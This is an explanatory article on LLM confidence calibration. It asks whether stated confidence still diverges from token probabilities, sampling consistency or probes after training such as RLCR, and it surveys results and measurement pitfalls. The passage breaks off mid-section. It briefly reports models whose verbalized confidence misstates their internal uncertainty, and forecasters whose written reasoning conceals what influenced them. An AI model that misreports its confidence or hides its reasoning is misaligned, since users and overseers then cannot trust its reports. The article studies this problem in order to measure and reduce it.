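# Detecting residual disagreement between internal and verbalized confidence after calibration training

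## What is a residual disagreement between confidence signals?

A large language model can state how sure it is of an answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, it might reply "Canberra, 90%." That percentage is its verbalized confidence. Developers can fine-tune the model (train it further) until its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right, but the number still may not reflect the model's own uncertainty. A residual disagreement is a mismatch that remains after this training between the stated number and another measure of uncertainty that researchers take from the same model.

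Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 100 factual questions, states 70% confidence in every answer, and gets 70 right. Its stated confidence matches its accuracy on average. Someone then asks the model each question ten more times. On 60 questions it gives the same answer every time, and 57 of those answers are right. On the other 40 its answers vary, and the original answer is right in only 13 cases. The consistency of the model's answers therefore separates the questions it can handle from the ones it mostly can't, while its stated confidence is 70% for both groups. Its hidden states (the lists of numbers that its layers compute while processing a question) may also separate them.

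### Calibration and the scores that measure it

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. The usual test is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its size. A model that always states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30. The invented model is calibrated, so its ECE is zero.

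The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. An answer given with 70% confidence scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, and the invented model averages 0.21. If it had stated 95% on the 60 steady questions and 32.5% on the rest, it would have averaged about 0.12, and its ECE would still have been zero.

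AUROC measures only how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant 70% gets 0.5, which is chance level, and the two-level version gets about 0.86.

The Brier score splits into three parts: Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution is how far the accuracy in each confidence bin departs from the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on that overall accuracy. ECE covers only the reliability part. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, computed the split for small Qwen2.5 models that had received no calibration training. On 842 questions, stated confidence had a better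 ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but it had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, stated confidence after recalibration never rose above 0.5. It stayed near the overall rate of right answers, 28%, which can keep calibration error low even when confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

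Calibration training fine-tunes a model to make its verbalized confidence match either its accuracy or an internal signal, meaning any measure of uncertainty that does not rely on the stated number. The training uses either supervised learning, where a loss function penalizes distance from a target, or reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on the model's stated confidence and the quality of its answer.

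Calibration training can produce large gains. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely moved (0.345 to 0.358). A model with that accuracy could get a Brier score of about 0.23 by stating 36% every time, so the trained model's stated confidence in this case does separate correct from incorrect answers to some degree. The scores don't show where that ability comes from.

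### Four signals, none of them the true one

Verbalized confidence is the signal a user reads. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) elicited it with a widely used prompt that asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Its weakness is that models generate it like any other text, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites results suggesting that the numbers imitate how people write about certainty in the training data. The numbers also tend to cluster near the maximum. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give a near-maximal percentage more than 90% of the time when simply asked for one.

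A token score is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean of these probabilities so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The score measures how probable a particular string of words is at one point in a text, which may differ from the probability that the answer is correct. It also depends heavily on the surrounding text. In Kim and Kang's tests, the same answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them.

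Sampling consistency is how often the model gives the same answer to the same question, or how concentrated its answers are. For free text, someone has to decide which answers agree. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) counts contradictions, so "1961" and "August 4, 1961" agree as a date of birth. Multiple-choice questions don't require sampling. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) compute consistency directly from the option probabilities as 1 − H/log M, where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over the M options. The value is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Consistency does not reveal errors the model makes every time. Sampling also takes more compute, with ten samples needing about ten times as much as one answer.

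A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts something, such as correctness, from a model's hidden states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) recorded the hidden state at the end of each question, before the model began to answer, and fitted a linear regression to predict the share of 50 sampled answers that would be right. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though the model hadn't been asked about its confidence. An accurate probe shows that someone with labelled examples can recover this information from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be picking up little more than the wording of the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. At the earliest layer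 where the probes worked, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well in 9 of 11 fact-recall settings.

None of the four is by definition the model's true confidence, so researchers choose one as the reference. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) uses confidence derived from the output probabilities, while *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement among samples. A model's verbalized confidence could match one of these references but not the other, so any claim of residual disagreement has to name the internal signal and how it was measured.

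### Disagreement in level, in order and in response

Two signals disagree in level when one is uniformly higher than the other. If stated confidence is 20 points above sampling consistency on every question, both signals rank the questions identically, and subtracting 20 points from stated confidence closes the gap. *Direct Confidence Alignment* bases its metrics on this kind of difference, subtracting internal confidence from stated confidence for each response. A level gap is the mildest kind of disagreement because stated confidence still contains all the information in the internal signal.

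Disagreement in order means the signals rank questions differently. For example, a model might state 80% confidence on one question and 60% on another, but give more consistent sampled answers on the second. Applying the same rescaling to every question can't fix this without reversing the stated ranking somewhere. Average scores can hide the disagreement because two predictors with similar average calibration can give very different confidence on individual items, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) points out. In Ghosh and colleagues' untrained models, the rank correlation between raw stated confidence and probe output was 0.086, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

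Disagreement in response occurs when a change in the input affects the two confidence signals differently. For example, after a user objects to an answer, the model's stated confidence may drop from 90% to 50%, even though it still gives the same answer nine times in ten when asked again with the objection in context. Or the stated confidence may hold while the answers become inconsistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe sycophancy, the tendency to drift toward a user's opinion, as a failure of invariance, in which the output shifts with a feature of the input that is irrelevant to the task. Applied to confidence, this idea becomes a test of whether both signals shift together. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a related result in models that forecast events. Probes detected changes in the hidden states after a perturbation, even where the model's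 written reasoning concealed the perturbation's influence. Because that mismatch involved written reasoning and not a stated percentage, it makes disagreement in response between confidence signals plausible but does not demonstrate it. An evaluation that asks each question once, in one wording, cannot detect this kind of disagreement, however many questions it includes.

### Matching the truth and matching the model

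Stated confidence can be judged by whether it matches the model's accuracy, which Liu and colleagues call factual calibration, or by whether it matches the model's own uncertainty, which they call faithful calibration. They warn that a model may look calibrated in the factual sense and still misreport its internal confidence. Most calibration research has dealt with the factual sense, according to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

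The standards conflict when a model confidently repeats a wrong answer. Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its chance of answering correctly is 1%, but its consistency, by the entropy formula, is about 0.88. No single confidence number can satisfy both standards, because it would have to be close to zero to match the truth and close to 90% to match the model's own uncertainty.

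Training methods differ in what they adjust the stated confidence toward. *ConfTuner* (2025) adjusts it toward the correctness of the answer, using a version of the Brier score adapted to tokens, whereas *Direct Confidence Alignment* adjusts it toward the token-based signal, whether or not that signal is accurate. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two approaches by measuring how often answers at each level of consistency are right, then training the model to state that accuracy. If answers with 90% consistency are right 70% of the time, the target is 70%. This reduced overconfidence in GPT-4.1-mini, but it doesn't fully resolve the conflict between the two approaches, because right and wrong answers with the same consistency still get the same target.

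Liu and colleagues regard some trade-off between the two standards as inherent and leave the choice to the application. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs a stated confidence that matches the model's accuracy, while an auditor checking whether the model reports its internal confidence faithfully needs one that matches that internal confidence. A residual disagreement is therefore not automatically a defect. If a model repeats the same answer every time but states 20% confidence in it, and is usually wrong on such questions, its stated confidence predicts its accuracy well despite being far from its consistency.

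### What the training may have done

At least three things could explain why a model's stated confidence has become well calibrated, and we can't tell which from the calibration score alone.

Calibration training may connect an internal confidence signal to the stated number. Miao and Ungar argue that before this training, models have a readout failure, meaning that they encode information about their accuracy but don't use it when stating confidence. In three model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the direction in the hidden states that tracked accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the one that tracked stated confidence. Training might therefore only need to connect the two. Guo and colleagues interpret their own result this way, because after training the confidence tokens separated right from wrong answers more cleanly, while the model's representations kept most of their earlier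 shape. The same pattern could also occur if the model had learned to produce better numbers from some other source.

The other source could be cues in the question. A model may learn during training that it does badly on obscure biographies and well on arithmetic, and state 30% confidence on biographies and 90% on arithmetic. This can greatly lower the ECE and even raise AUROC, although the number stays uninformative within each topic. Yax and colleagues compare this to an outside observer learning from the model's results. In their experiments with ten models, trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and answer consistency on more distant ones, so a single model can combine both sources. They measured confidence with a trained probe, so it remains open whether verbalized confidence behaves the same way.

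The internal signal may also have changed, because fine-tuning alters the weights that produce the answers, and with them the token probabilities, the samples and the hidden states. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that ordinary post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, significantly worsens the calibration of token probabilities. Calibration training could shift the internal signals as well, in either direction. For example, a model might state 70% confidence both before and after training, while its sampling consistency falls from 95% to 70%. The two signals would then agree only because the answers had become less consistent, but someone who tested only the trained model could conclude that it had learned to report its uncertainty.

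## What does calibration training reward, and what can it leave unrepaired?

Calibration training pushes stated confidence toward a target, either the correctness of the answers or an internal signal. From the target, we can work out what perfectly successful training would produce, but actual training often falls well short of that.

### Correctness as the target

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model gains nothing by expressing doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for badly placed confidence and called the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward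 is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81. At 50%, the figures are 0.75 and 0.25.

Suppose the answer has a probability s of being right. With probability s the reward is 1 − (1 − q)², and otherwise it is −q². The average of the two is

s(2q − q²) − (1 − s)q² = 2sq − q²

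which also equals s² − (q − s)². This is greatest when q = s. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 90% earns 0.45, and stating 100% earns 0.40.

At q = s the expected reward is s², which rises with s, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under the squared penalty alone, a model could score perfectly by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. The correctness term removes that incentive, but only because the squared penalty can never exceed 1. With a logarithmic penalty instead, even with the correctness term, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

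*ConfTuner* reaches the same optimum through supervised fine-tuning. Just before the model states its confidence, the method takes the probability pᵢ that the model assigns to each number i from 0 to 100. The loss is the sum over i of pᵢ(correct − i/100)², which is the squared error averaged over all the numbers the model could state. RLCR instead scores one sampled number at a time. For an answer with success probability s, the expected squared error of stating i% is s(1 − s) + (i/100 − s)², so the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to s.

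### What the success probability depends on

Damani and colleagues note that once the model has written an answer, the answer's objective probability of being right is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. The s in the derivation is therefore the share of right answers among all the cases that look the same to the model when it states its confidence.

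If the computations of the invented model from earlier distinguish its steady questions from the rest, its best strategy is to state 95% on the steady questions and 32.5% on the others. This gives an average reward of about 0.58, compared with 0.49 for stating 70% every time. The RLCR reward is therefore higher when the model's stated confidence separates the two groups, while ECE does not measure that separation.

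If training reaches a true optimum, the model's stated confidence already uses all the usable information the model has. Adding an internal signal computed from the same text and hidden states should then not improve predictions of whether an answer is correct, and researchers can test whether it does.

The meaning of a positive result on that test depends on the signal. Measuring sampling consistency takes about ten more answers, and a model that states its confidence after a single answer may be unable to compute what the others would have been. Training may therefore have reached the best that one pass allows even if consistency adds information. That limit can't explain why a probe that reads the hidden state just before the stated number adds information, at least if the probe's training examples resemble those used in calibration training.

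The test also can't show whether an accurate confidence score comes from the model's own uncertainty or from cues in the question, because equally accurate scores earn the same reward.

Some methods reward a stated confidence that differs from the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains confidence toward the average of the answer's correctness and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. This target is less noisy than correctness alone, but the best confidence under it is about 0.56 times the probability that this particular answer is right plus 0.44 times the model's average success on the question. If a model solves a problem half the time, but its reasoning on this attempt makes the answer 90% likely to be right, the optimal stated confidence is about 73%.

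### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on two datasets. The first contained 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model sometimes lacked the evidence it needed. On held-out questions of this kind, ECE was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, with similar accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other datasets, average ECE was 0.21 after RLCR, 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 before either kind of training. The second dataset contained 15,000 maths problems. After RLCR on these, ECE was 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on other datasets.

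Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the written analysis of uncertainty. The HotpotQA model's ECE rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, and the ordinarily trained model's ECE was still 0.34 when they asked it to write one.

Three other groups have since trained models with the same reward: Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*; Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*; and Fan and colleagues. Each group used it as a baseline for its own method, so it had no incentive to make the reward look good. The table gives their results alongside the original ones. In brackets after each Brier score is the score that a model of the same accuracy would get if it always stated its average accuracy as its confidence.

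| Study | Model and training data | ECE, in distribution | AUROC | Brier (constant) | ECE, out of distribution | AUROC | Brier (constant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 (0.24) | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 (0.25) |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 (0.20) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.28 (0.25) |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.28 (0.25) |
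| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.17 (0.22) | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.26 (0.25) |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B (distilled), maths | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.29 (0.25) | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.30 (0.24) |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.14 (0.23) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 (0.25) |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, maths | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.17 (0.22) | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.23 (0.25) |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.15 (0.25) | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.19 (0.25) |

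The studies used different test sets, so the rows aren't a ranking. Fan and colleagues tested the maths model on code and the code model on maths, while the other studies tested on general reasoning and factual questions.

Out of distribution, the constant would have had the better Brier score in five of the eight runs. The comparison favors the constant a little, because it relies on the model's accuracy on new material, which nobody knows in advance. Still, it shows how much of the calibration is tied to the training data. In most of these runs the AUROC stays well above 0.5, so stated confidence still ranks answers to some degree, and the main error is in its overall level. Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B is the exception, with an AUROC of 0.54, so its stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar material.

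Calibration training sometimes lowers accuracy too, even though the optimum involves no trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Lee and Lee's distilled Llama model got 52.1% of maths questions right after RLCR, compared with 59.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Other signals sometimes separate correct from incorrect answers better than the confidence that an RLCR-trained model states. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues found that the average token probability of the ordinarily trained model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence, although it was poorly calibrated. On maths, a second model fine-tuned to grade the first one's answers reached 0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR. These signals come from different models than the stated confidence does, so the comparison doesn't demonstrate a residual disagreement inside one model, but it suggests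 that RLCR's stated confidence could have separated right from wrong answers better. With a brief supervised stage before RLCR, stated confidence also reached 0.78 on maths.

### Do the stated numbers fit together?

Damani and colleagues also ran two checks on whether the model's stated confidences are consistent with one another. In one, they held an answer fixed and had the model write several fresh analyses of it, each ending in a confidence. For most answers, the confidence varied little. This suggests that the stated confidences contain little noise, but a model that always stated 80% would do even better on this check.

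The other check, which is harder to pass, is whether a model's confidences in different answers add up to no more than 1 when only one answer can be right. The researchers sampled several answers per question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. A model that always states 80% would fail as soon as it gave two different answers, because its total would be 1.6. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered tightly around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, though by less than the ordinarily trained model's totals did. The RLCR model therefore still gives high confidence to contradictory answers.

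A large residual disagreement can remain even when the stated confidences for a model's different answers total exactly 1, because the check ignores how often each answer appears. Suppose a model answers "Vienna" nine times out of ten with 30% confidence and "Graz" once with 70%. The confidences total 1, but stated confidence and sampling consistency rank the two answers in opposite orders.

### A handful of favourite numbers

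Calibration training doesn't reliably stop models from stating the same few high numbers. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per maths question from three reasoning models without calibration training (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B). Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones. They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few distinct values per question. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the hard maths problems in MinervaMath than on the easier ones in Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

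Fan and colleagues measured how concentrated Qwen3-8B's stated confidence values were on maths and code. They computed an effective number of levels, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each stated value. For example, a model that states 90% on seven answers in ten, 80% on two and 100% on one uses three values but has about 1.9 effective levels. The effective number was in single digits for the untrained model and remained so after RLCR and after DCPO, a related method that scores the answer and the stated confidence separately. The RLCR model used about 15 distinct values across the whole maths evaluation. On code, the DCPO model stated its highest value for half of all answers.

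Clustering alone doesn't prove that training failed. Both RLCR and *ConfTuner* penalize random variation in the stated confidence, because the expected squared error of a varying number is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. An optimal model would state the same number each time it was in the same situation, so successful training should produce low variety within one question. A few values could even be enough across questions if success probabilities were also clustered. They largely were in Wang and colleagues' training data, because Qwen3-8B solved many of the problems either every time or never. However, ideal stated confidences for those problems would cluster at 0% and 100%, while the trained models' numbers cluster mostly at the high end, for right and wrong answers alike.

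Verbalized confidence still helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones after RLCR. Its average AUROC over Wang and colleagues' eight maths test sets was 0.82, up from 0.72 before RLCR, though this gain is hard to reconcile with the flat curve they report from training. A model that mostly states a few confidence values can still give the higher ones to answers that are more likely to be correct.

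After calibration training, a model's probabilities over the possible confidence digits can still rank its answers better than the number it states. Fan and colleagues replaced each number stated by the trained models with an average over the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model had given each one. If a model states 0.8 after assigning probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to the digits 7, 8 and 9, the average is 0.79. For DCPO on code, this raised AUROC from 0.776 to 0.849. For RLCR, AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.852 on maths and hardly changed on code, and ECE did not improve in either domain. Part of the gain comes from breaking ties between answers that had received the same number. The digit average is also not an independent measure of uncertainty, because it comes from the same place in the text as the stated confidence.

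### Why training stops short

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how reinforcement learning explores. The model learns only from the numbers it actually states, so a value that it almost never states almost never gets rewarded. They prove that the push toward any value is proportional to the probability of stating it:

push toward value i = pᵢ × (expected reward of i − average expected reward)

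Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 90% with probability 0.98 and 50% with probability 0.02. Stating 50% is clearly better, but the training push toward it is only about 0.003. If the model had started out stating the two numbers equally often, the push would have been 0.04, about thirteen times as strong. The optimum is the same in both cases, and enough training might reach it from the first starting point, but a run of ordinary length may not.

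*ConfTuner* doesn't depend on which numbers happen to be sampled, because its loss covers every number from 0 to 100. But the gradient of that loss has the same factor pᵢ, so it is also weak for numbers that start out improbable. The results vary a lot by model. After training on HotpotQA, ECE on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. On grade-school maths, Qwen's ECE was 0.13 both before and after training. A concentrated starting distribution might explain Qwen's results, but the experiment didn't test that. Although the loss has a provably correct optimum, one of the three models remained badly overconfident after training. *ConfTuner* interprets its strong overall results as a sign that stated confidence now matches the model's underlying uncertainty, but ECE and AUROC compare confidence only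 with correctness.

The best evidence that RLCR stops early comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues added a supervised stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between its own correctness (0 or 1) and the share of the 50 that were correct. They balanced the training data so that every target value appeared equally often. During this stage, the model learned to state its confidence from all the responses but learned reasoning only from the correct ones.

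Starting from CalibSFT, Qwen3-8B trained with the same RLCR reward reached a Brier score of 0.128 instead of 0.144 on maths, and 0.232 instead of 0.311 out of distribution. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on maths and from 0.69 to 0.71 out of distribution. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved on all three calibration measures. RLCR alone had therefore left Qwen3-8B less well calibrated than it could be. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the wider spread of starting values, because CalibSFT also gave the model new information, its success rate on each question.

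Fan and colleagues changed the output instead. Their method, CREDO, replaces the written numeral with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and the model's confidence is the probability of the first relative to the second. Training can adjust this value directly because it isn't sampled. In a single-seed comparison on maths, CREDO reached an AUROC of 0.933 and an ECE of 0.094, against 0.837 and 0.167 for RLCR. When the researchers kept the two tokens but trained them only through the reward, ECE rose to 0.262, which supports their view that the indirect training signal is a large part of the problem. CREDO also makes the model more accurate, so the scores don't isolate the quality of its confidence. A user would see a probability taken from the model's output distribution rather than a number the model wrote, so CREDO bypasses verbalized confidence without repairing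 it.

### An internal signal as the target

If training penalizes the distance between stated confidence and an internal signal, a model minimizes the penalty by stating the signal's value, even when the signal is inaccurate. The model described earlier, which gave a wrong option a probability of 0.97, would minimize its penalty by stating 97%.

*Direct Confidence Alignment* trains a model's stated confidence to match the probability of its answer token in multiple-choice questions. It uses direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. If a model answers B and states 95%, but the token "B" had a probability of 62%, the rejected text is the original response and the preferred text is the same response with 95% changed to 62%. The model can therefore learn only from the difference in the stated number.

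The method clearly worked on only one of the three models. For Gemma-2-9B, averaged over four datasets, the gap between stated confidence and token probability shrank from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points, and the rank correlation between them rose from 0.34 to 0.42. For Mistral-7B, the gap grew from 23.0 to 48.9 points and the correlation fell from 0.19 to 0.13. For Llama-3.2-3B, the gap grew from 38.7 to 44.0 points and the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.23. The spread of the gap shrank on all three models, but for Mistral and Llama this only means that the larger gap was more uniform.

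Even the success with Gemma is ambiguous. Before training, its internal and verbalized confidence both already lay mostly between 90% and 100%, so most of the preferred texts contained a number in that range. *Direct Confidence Alignment* acknowledges that some of the improvement may be a collapse toward high values. This would shrink the gap without making the verbalized number more responsive to the model's uncertainty. A collapse alone would not explain the higher rank correlation, but at a correlation of 0.42 the two signals still rank many questions differently.

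The training also changed the answers. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, fell from 33% to 21%, while Llama's accuracy on science questions rose from 47% to 64%. The token probabilities probably changed too, so it is hard to tell how much of any change in agreement came from changes in stated confidence.

Other researchers have trained models to state the output of a probe or the agreement among their own samples. Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Sampling to Cognition* that the usual sampling target, the share of sampled answers that are right, is too coarse. Suppose a model gets three of ten samples right on each of two questions. The usual target is 30% for both, even if the seven wrong answers are identical on one question, which suggests a firm false belief, and all different on the other, which looks more like guessing.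 Their alternative, CogConf, also accounts for how varied the wrong answers are and how often the model declines to answer. Their training method, CogAlign, fits stated confidence to CogConf. They report better calibration on six question-answering datasets, some outside the training domain, without losing accuracy. However, CogConf is only partly an internal signal, because counting the right answers requires an answer key. A model's stated confidence could match CogConf perfectly and still disagree with the model's token scores.

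## How must the signals be measured for a gap to be real?

A gap between stated confidence and a token score can appear or disappear depending on how the token score was measured. Suppose a researcher measures the original model's token scores after a bare question, but the trained model's scores under the prompt used in calibration training. If the scores averaged 0.149 and 0.732, as in Kim and Kang's tests mentioned earlier, and the model stated 85% confidence both before and after training, the gap would seem to narrow from 70 points to 12 even if the training did nothing.

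### One answer, three contexts

Kim and Kang tested five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, giving 20 model-dataset settings. The question sets were TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science), TruthfulQA, and four subjects from MMLU (exam questions). The model gave a guess and the probability that the guess was right in a single reply. The researchers then held the guess, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed, so that only the token score could change.

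To read a token score, they fed the model some text followed by the fixed answer. They did this in three contexts:

- In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the fixed answer opens the model's reply.
- In the "Answer:" slot, the user's message is the question alone, and the reply opens with "Answer:" and then the fixed answer.
- In the "Guess:" slot, the user's message is the full prompt asking for a guess and a probability, and the reply opens with "Guess:". This is where the model originally produced the answer.

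| Signal | Mean score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score, bare context | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, "Answer:" slot | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, "Guess:" slot | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | not reported | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The gap in each setting is the metric for stated confidence minus the metric for the token score. Moving from the bare context to the "Guess:" slot shifted the ECE gap by an average of 0.287, nearly as much as its average size in the bare context, 0.304. The AUROC gap shifted by an average of 0.189, more than its average size in the bare context, 0.145. Under each metric, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only cases where the gap's 95% interval excluded zero in both contexts.

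The table doesn't show the ECE shift clearly because the token score's calibration improved in some settings and worsened in others. The average token score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of 20 settings in the bare context, but above it in all 20 in the "Guess:" slot. The context with the better ECE therefore depends largely on the model's accuracy. The "Guess:" slot had the better ECE in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%.

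The AUROC result is a bigger problem for anyone looking for disagreement in how the signals rank answers. The token score's AUROC rose in all 20 settings, and rescaling can't explain that. Recalibration doesn't make the contexts interchangeable either. Kim and Kang fitted a curve in one context to convert token scores into probabilities of being right, then applied it to the same answers in the other context. The Brier score was worse than with a curve fitted in the matching context, by 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other.

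The shift was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters. But all the tests used short English answers without prior reasoning, and RLCR trains models to reason first. That reasoning is then part of the context, so a high token score may mean only that the written reasoning leads to that answer.

### Why the instruction matters more than the position

The bare context and the "Answer:" slot differ only in where the answer begins. Moving between them changed the average AUROC gap from 0.134 to 0.153, still in favor of stated confidence. When Kim and Kang then replaced the plain question with an instruction to give only a short guess, the gap became −0.019, slightly favoring the token score. The full confidence prompt brought it to −0.055. The ECE gap also shifted less when the position changed (0.031) than when the instruction did (0.175).

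A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer a plain question in a full sentence. "Canberra" may get a low probability as the first word because "The" is more probable, not because the model has low confidence that Canberra is the capital. The short-guess instruction tells the model not to write a complete sentence, which removes much of this effect.

In the multiple-choice results, where even the bare context asked for a single letter, the ECE shift was 0.057 or less for four of the five models, which fits this explanation. For Qwen3.5-9B, the shift was still 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU, so the expected form of the answer can't be the whole explanation.

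Studies need to report more about a prompt than whether it asked for confidence. In one sequence of edits, adding the request for a probability raised the average token score from 0.663 to 0.732 but changed its AUROC by only −0.002. Switching between two prompts that both left out the request changed which signal was better in 4 settings under ECE and 3 under AUROC.

### Which answer is scored, and who counts it as right

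The stated confidence, the token score and the correctness label must all refer to the same answer. Computing the token score for the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own breaks this rule. In the "Guess:" slot, this mistake lowered the average token score from 0.732 to 0.273. It also raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783, because the reference answer is much more probable when the model's own answer agrees with it. The higher AUROC is not evidence of a better internal signal, since the score relies on the answer key.

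Token scores also favor answers that the model produced in the same context. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction. In the bare context, where the model had produced neither set, the two sets had almost the same average score. In the "Guess:" slot, the answers generated there scored 0.187 higher than the other set.

The grading rule also affects the measured gap. By default, Kim and Kang accepted an answer if it contained a correct answer or was contained in one. When they required an exact match, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 38.7% in the 15 settings without TruthfulQA. In the bare context, this moved the ECE gap by 0.181 on average, always in favor of the token score, because that score was mostly too low and accuracy fell closer to it. In the "Guess:" slot, where both signals were already too high, the gap moved by only 0.005. If calibration training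 changes the length of a model's answers, a strict rule could therefore change the measured gap even when the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

Other choices had smaller effects. Using the probability of the first token instead of the geometric mean over all tokens changed the ECE gap by 0.054 to 0.060, depending on the context. Other ways of estimating ECE changed it by 0.027 or less.

### Stated confidence in a supplied answer

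Verbalized confidence has its own measurement problems. Kim and Kang put an answer they chose after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. This method seems harmless, since average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any setting when the supplied answer was the model's own.

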